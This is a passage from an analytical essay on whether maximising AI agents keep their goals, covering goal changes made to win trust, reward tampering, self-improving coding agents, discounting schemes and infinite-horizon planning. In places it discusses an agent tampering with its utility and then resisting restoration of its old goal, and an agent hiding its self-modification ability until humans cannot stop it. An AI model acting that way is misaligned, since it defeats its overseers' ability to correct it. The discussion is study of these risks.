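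Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips could make 100 more with Alice's help, and promises her a reward that would leave it with 20 fewer. Once Alice had helped, giving her the reward would only reduce the number of paperclips, so the agent wouldn't do it. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. If the agent visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, Alice will help and the agent will gain 80 paperclips. The change is good according to the agent's original utility function, so a perfectly realistic agent would make it.

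The same logic can lead to stranger changes. If two agents must agree how to split $100, one that would hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents would both get nothing. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies would make them to hurt it. Their attacks would then increase the number of paperclips, which was all the agent originally wanted.

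A series of such bargains could reverse an agent's goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its utility function to value both products equally. The two agents then meet a powerful third agent that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both accept, because under their new utility functions the extra thumbtacks would make up for having no paperclips. The first agent agreed to every change, but it now wants fewer paperclips, the opposite of its original goal.

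The agent could have protected itself by ruling out from the start any later change that was bad by its original standard. But its allies would then have had less reason to trust it, because they would have known its original goal still limited what it would agree to.

Miller and colleagues think that whether an agent keeps its goal depends on its rivals. An agent far more powerful than all others can keep its goal, since it doesn't need anyone's trust. One with a few strong rivals will probably make some changes. If many equally advanced agents are fighting for the resources they need to survive, each might gain a slight advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about being a good ally. Unless they agree to limit these changes, the survivors would end up with nearly the same utility function and give almost no weight to their original goals. These agents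 change their own goals to avoid being replaced, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model, selection replaces agents with uncompetitive policies.

An agent may be able to win trust without changing its goal. A good reputation can be enough, though Miller and colleagues doubt it would be when the gain from cheating is large. An agent that follows updateless decision theory might pay Alice anyway, because it would have wanted to commit to paying her. It would still have to show her how it makes decisions, which may be no easier than showing her its goal. Others would also have good reason to doubt an agent that claims to have changed its goal, since it might be pretending or might have hidden a program that later restores the old one.

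### Setting one's own utility to the maximum

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, expects a designed superintelligence to abandon its goal for a simpler reason. His example is a program that puts numbered blocks in order by sliding them around a grid. It loses a point for each move and gains 100 if the blocks are in order. The puzzle takes two moves, so the highest score is 98. If the program can rewrite this scoring rule, its utility function, it can set its score to infinity without sorting anything, and then has no reason to do anything else.

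Menezes argues that a superintelligence would, by definition, find a way around any protection a human could invent for its utility function. He thinks good protection could even be dangerous, because the system would be both powerful and active for longer. He makes an exception for systems that evolve, since those that stop trying to survive die out.

His argument shows that a superintelligence could change its utility function, but not that it would want to. The program in his example is hedonistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because it judges the change by the utility function it would have afterwards. A realistic program would judge it by its original function, which gives −1 for taking one step and leaving the blocks unsorted. Miller and colleagues make a similar objection. They think that if an agent tampers with the number that records its success, its real goal was to raise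 that number, and its designers were wrong to believe otherwise.

Everitt and colleagues warn that some trained systems may still turn out to be hedonistic if designers build them to maximise the utility they receive at each step, as in reinforcement learning. They also doubt that such an agent would always become inert. If it gets the maximum utility for every step it survives, it may try to stay running forever and stop anyone from restoring its old utility function. It would then persistently pursue a goal other than the one its designers gave it.

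### What researchers measure in self-improving systems

Some AI systems already rewrite themselves repeatedly. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code. Each version can produce several modified versions, forming a family tree, and a search procedure selects which branch to extend.

Earlier systems of this kind favoured versions that scored well on programming tests, on the assumption that a better programmer would also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that this assumption doesn't always hold. Suppose version A solves 50% of the test problems and its descendants average 45%, while version B solves 40% and its descendants average 60%. Selecting only by a version's own score would favour A, even though B's descendants do better. The researchers therefore propose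 judging a version by how well all its descendants perform.

The system's name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the paper's authors. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The new system relies on test results instead of proof, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle. However, a version's own results poorly predict its successors' abilities.

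Neither the programming score nor the ability to produce better descendants shows whether an agent keeps its goal. In these experiments, the search procedure applies a fixed external standard, so the work can continue towards the same goal even if no version of the agent has that goal itself. To test whether a goal persists, researchers would have to give it to the first version, let each version choose its successor, and check whether later versions still pursued it when nobody was scoring them.

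## Does a goal for the far future define a best plan?

An agent that kept its utility function through every rewrite would still have to work out what to do. A maximiser chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, which assumes that such a plan exists. One nearly always does if the goal ends next year, but if the goal has no end date, there may be no best plan, depending on how the agent weighs early outcomes against late ones.

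### Discounting at a constant rate

Most models use geometric (or exponential) discounting, as the earlier examples did. If each year of delay multiplies an outcome's value by γ, a reward of 1 in every year from now on is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ).

This sum is the agent's effective horizon, because the agent values the endless stream exactly as much as that many undiscounted years of it. At a discount of 1% a year, γ is 0.99 and the effective horizon is 100 years. About 63% of the total weight falls in the first century, and 0.004% after the first thousand years.

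At a discount rate of 1% a year, an outcome a million years away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so an agent with this discount rate would rather have one paperclip today than turn each of those atoms into a paperclip in a million years. Like the space-probe builder described earlier, it might keep expanding for a very long time, but each step would have to produce enough benefit within a few centuries to be worth taking. For an outcome a million years away to count half as much as one today, the discount rate would have to be about 0.00007% a year.

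Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention one justification for a discount rate, which is that the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. On this basis, an agent that kept five well-repaired copies of itself, with a 1 in 100 quadrillion chance of failure each year, would have an effective horizon of 100 quadrillion years.

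Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, faced this question in designing AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler programs a higher starting probability, learns from what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter considered the horizon, or how far ahead the agent plans, the only significant arbitrary choice in the design. Any constant discount rate sets a time scale, and a goal such as "make paperclips" doesn't determine whether that scale is a century or 100 quadrillion years.

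### Discounting that changes the agent's plans

Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent might value a reward of size *A* that is *t* years away at *A* ÷ (1 + *t*). Suppose the agent can have 10 now or 15 next year. It values the 15 at 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5, so it takes the 10. Facing the same choice with the same formula ten years earlier, it would have valued the 10 at 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 and the 15 at 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25, and would have planned to wait.

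People often do something similar. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent avoids such reversals in every environment if and only if, at any age, its discount weights are all the same multiple of the ones it started with. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't affect any choice, so the agent always makes the same trade-off between, say, the year 3000 and the year 3001.

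| Way of discounting | Weight of a reward | Keeps to its plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Falls by a constant proportion with each year of delay | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1 ÷ (1 + delay) | No |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next few steps, 0 after that | No |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 until a set date, 0 after that | Yes |
| Power | 1 ÷ (date)², counting from the agent's start | Yes |
| None | Always 1 | Yes, if the total is finite |

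Geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme in which the weight depends on the delay alone. The others tie the weights to dates.

A moving horizon can make an agent put off a task forever. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward, which is 1/2 if it acts at once, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. An agent that cares only about the present step and the next one prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the next step, it prefers 3/4 to 2/3 and waits again, and it continues this way without ever collecting the reward. An agent that discounts rewards by 10% a step waits two steps and takes the 3/4. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have a moving horizon, but they seldom get stuck because few games reward waiting in this way.

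Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, produced the same behaviour in a simulation. Their agent knew its environment exactly. It could take 4 points at any step, or give up the small rewards for six steps in a row and get 1,000. A patient agent earned 33,000 points in 200 steps. At one setting, an agent with hyperbolic discounting planned at every step to take 4 points now and start working towards the 1,000 at the next step, and so earned 792 points.

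Slight inconsistencies do less harm. Lattimore and Hutter proved a limit on how much an agent can lose through them, and concluded that rounding errors in its weights won't cause serious trouble. But the limit depends on the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next, and they constructed a case in which the agent loses almost as much as the limit allows. An agent that plans over millions of steps could therefore lose a lot through very small changes.

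### When an agent disagrees with its later self

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that economists would still call an agent with such preferences rational. Its preferences at each moment can be complete and transitive, and it disagrees with its later self as two people might disagree. They think that an AI system's utility function will almost certainly be inconsistent over time if it emerges unpredictably from the system's code, because most ways of discounting are inconsistent. A system could also pick up the inconsistency from human preferences, and larger language models' answers about delayed rewards fit a hyperbolic curve better than an exponential one.

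An agent that foresees the disagreement has a reason to change its utility function. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest replacing the weight 1 ÷ (1 + *t*) with 1 ÷ (1 + *t* + *m*), where *m* is the time since the change. If the agent in the earlier example makes this change ten years before the choice, it will still compare 10 ÷ 11 with 15 ÷ 12 when the time comes, so it will wait for the 15.

The change would also make the agent extremely patient. Before the change, a one-year delay halves the value of an immediate reward, but a million years after it, the same drop takes a delay of another million years.

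The agent might not make the change. Its creators may have prevented it, or it may find it easier to restrict its later self, for example by making that self less intelligent. It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer stop it. It may even decide against the change because it would take a few nanoseconds, during which the expansion of the universe would put some resources permanently out of reach.

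Relativity also complicates matters for an agent that spreads through space. A copy that travels at 99% of the speed of light for 100,000 years, as measured at home, ages only about 14,000 years. If the weights depend on the time elapsed on each copy's own clock, this copy and one that stayed home will weigh future rewards differently when they meet again, although they started with the same utility function.

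A group can be inconsistent even if none of its members is. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) notes that people who each discount at a constant rate may have a collective rate that isn't constant. Suppose two agents average the weights they give to each future year, and one discounts at 1% a year and the other at 5%. The average falls by 3% in the first year but by only about 1.1% in the year after the first hundred, because by then the impatient agent's weights are close to zero. If the agents take a fresh average every year, the rate for the coming year is always 3%, so they will keep making patient plans for a century ahead and abandoning them when the time comes.

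An inconsistent agent could instead treat its later selves as players in a game, and look for a plan that none of them would want to leave. Lattimore and Hutter proved, under certain assumptions, that at least one such plan always exists, but there may be several. For example, the agent with the two-step horizon acts now and gets 1/2 if it expects its next self to wait, but waits and gets 2/3 if it expects its next self to act. Either expectation can be correct, so the agent's preferences alone don't determine what it will do.

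### Counting every year equally

An agent that wants paperclips has no obvious reason to care when it makes them. But if it gives every year the same weight, making one paperclip a year forever and making two a year forever both add up to infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer the second plan. If a plan's gains and losses alternate (1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on), the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever, so the plan has no defined total value.

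The total number of paperclips may be finite, since usable energy will eventually run out. But if the agent assigns even a one-in-a-billion probability to making paperclips forever, the expected number is still infinite.

Even when the sums are finite for every sensible plan, there can be no best plan. Suppose an agent's resources double every century, and it can turn them all into paperclips only once. It could make 1 million paperclips now, 2 million in a century, or 4 million in two centuries. Whatever date it picks, waiting one more century would double the result. An agent that follows this reasoning at every date never makes any paperclips.

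Discounting solves the problem only if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate. At 1% a year, a century of delay reduces a reward's value to 37%, so the wait is worthwhile if it triples the agent's resources but not if it only doubles them. No physical agent can grow its resources exponentially forever, because the volume of space it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Any constant discount rate will therefore eventually exceed the growth rate. Without discounting, the agent keeps waiting as long as there is anything to gain.

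Hutter describes a similar case under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for *s* days in a row can then take *s*² days of holiday, and only holidays count as rewards. If it will live for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. If it will live for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. As its lifetime grows without limit, so does the time it should work before resting, and therefore an immortal agent never takes a holiday. Hutter expects AIXI to learn the rule and then make the same mistake.

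### Repairs

The simplest repair is to give the agent a fixed lifetime, which makes its plans consistent. Hutter suggested that a very large number of steps might be enough, such as 2 to the power of 65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. But the agent whose resources keep doubling would wait until the last possible moment, so its behaviour would depend almost entirely on the chosen end date. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon was a minor matter or a central problem for any AI system that plans.

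The horizon could instead grow with the agent's age. Hutter observes that people rarely plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. Similarly, under the power discounting in the table, about half the remaining weight at any age belongs to rewards that arrive after the agent has doubled its age. A million-year-old agent gives about half its remaining weight to what happens after it turns two million. The agent never changes its plans, yet at the start it gives less than a millionth of its total weight to everything after the first million years.

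Another approach keeps the infinite streams but ranks them by something other than their sum. Ranking them by their long-run average puts two paperclips a year above one. But wasting the first million years doesn't change that average, so the agent has no reason to start now. One could also call a plan better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This leaves some pairs of plans unranked because the lead keeps switching between them, which violates completeness. It also doesn't prevent endless postponement, since every later date still beats every earlier one.

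Putting an upper limit on utility doesn't guarantee that a best plan exists, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) show in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In their example, an agent gets 1 − 1/*t* if it first acts at step *t*, and nothing if it never acts. The reward can't exceed 1, but waiting one more step is always slightly better. The limit does let the agent choose a plan that is close to optimal, since acting at step 1,000 gets 0.999 and no other plan can beat that by more than 0.001. If the reward grew without limit as the agent waited, there would be no limit to how much more it could have got by acting later.

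Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to maximise any continuous utility function over complete histories, and prove that an optimal policy then exists. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. The utility function in the example is not continuous because, after a million steps of waiting, the utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

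Continuity limits how much the far future can matter. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, then for any amount of utility, however small, there is a date after which nothing can change the total by more than that amount. That date can be arbitrarily late, so a maximiser with a trillion-year goal is well defined. The theorem does not cover a maximiser that cares equally about all of an endless future.

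A goal defined over histories also needs a value for histories that stop. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, and Wyeth and Hutter consider treating this either as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next. In one of their examples, an agent can choose at each step to earn 1 safely or to take a risk, with equal chances of earning 2 and of the history stopping. Each step counts half as much as the one before, and the weights sum to 1, so always playing safe is worth 1. If stopping means death, with no reward afterwards, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, and the agent cautiously assumes that it will then get the lowest reward the environment ever gives, which is 1, always taking the risk is worth 4/3. Which of the two policies is better therefore depends on how stopping is interpreted.

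*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that an endless task has no unique optimal solution until someone chooses a discounting scheme. The agent's starting beliefs also matter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes results showing that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its starting probabilities are badly chosen. For example, it might be so sure that any departure from its routine leads to disaster that it never tests the belief.

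### Aiming at a final state

An agent that cared only about how things end could avoid adding up years. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark doubts that this makes sense. He argues that, leaving quantum effects aside, a well-defined goal for the whole future would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But it isn't clear from physics that time will end, and an arrangement achieved earlier usually wouldn't last.

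The agent would also need to know how good each arrangement is. Tegmark puts the number of possible arrangements at more than a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Most contain no stars, planets or people, and human preferences give little guidance about which of these are better. He thinks only goals stated in physical quantities, such as entropy or the amount of computation in the universe, are certain to stay well defined as an AI system becomes more intelligent. Other goals could lose their meaning in an ontological crisis.

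His argument is weaker against goals about how history unfolds. For example, the author who wants a reader every year for a thousand years doesn't need the universe to end in any particular state. But if the author wants readers forever, the problem of comparing infinite streams returns.

### Approximating the best plan

Even when a best plan exists, no real agent could find it by exhaustive search, as Heylighen's chess calculation showed. AIXI's best plan is even harder to find, because no computer program can calculate AIXI's choices. Hutter designed a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length, but each extra bit doubles the work. With a limit of 300 bits, about 38 characters of text, it would have to consider more programs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

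Recent mathematics has not removed this obstacle. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, the time needed to find out whether any combination of yes-or-no values satisfies a logical formula grows exponentially (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). But according to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the new algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input that would fit in any computer's memory.

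A larger question, known as P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It was still publicly unsolved in late November 2026. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, and even a proof that it is yes might not provide a method fast enough to use (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

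These limits apply to exact solutions in the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do well with far less computation. Some algorithms also come closer to AIXI as they get more computing power, though the simplest of them need enormous increases for modest gains.

Other models of an agent include the approximation from the start. Levine describes one from neuroscience, in which a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent expects to observe. For example, an agent that strongly expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The agent also looks one step ahead and values what it would learn for its own sake. This is a substitute for working out how the information might help later, and it takes less computation. Without this value on learning, the agent would choose the same plans as an expected utility maximiser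 with a particular kind of utility function.

An approximation can change what an agent does over long periods, even if its goal never changes. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips. Its resources grow every year, it can spend them only once, and to save computation it looks only a thousand years ahead. Its best plan is to spend everything in year 1,000. A year later, it considers years up to 1,001, so it postpones spending by a year. If it does this every year, it never makes any paperclips, even though each plan is the best one for the period it considers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagined systems that put growth first and leave their paperclips or poems for later, and such systems could keep postponing in the same way.

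The agent could avoid this problem by fixing a final date, or by stopping growth once another year of it would add less than some small percentage. But the goal "as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify the date or the percentage, so either would have to come from the agent's designers, its training or its own arbitrary choice.

Modelling an agent as a maximiser therefore predicts its early behaviour better than its later behaviour. Under nearly all these ways of valuing the future, a patient agent with an open-ended goal should gather resources first. To predict when it will start using them, we would also need to know how it discounts the future, how it decides when to stop waiting and which shortcuts it takes when it plans.
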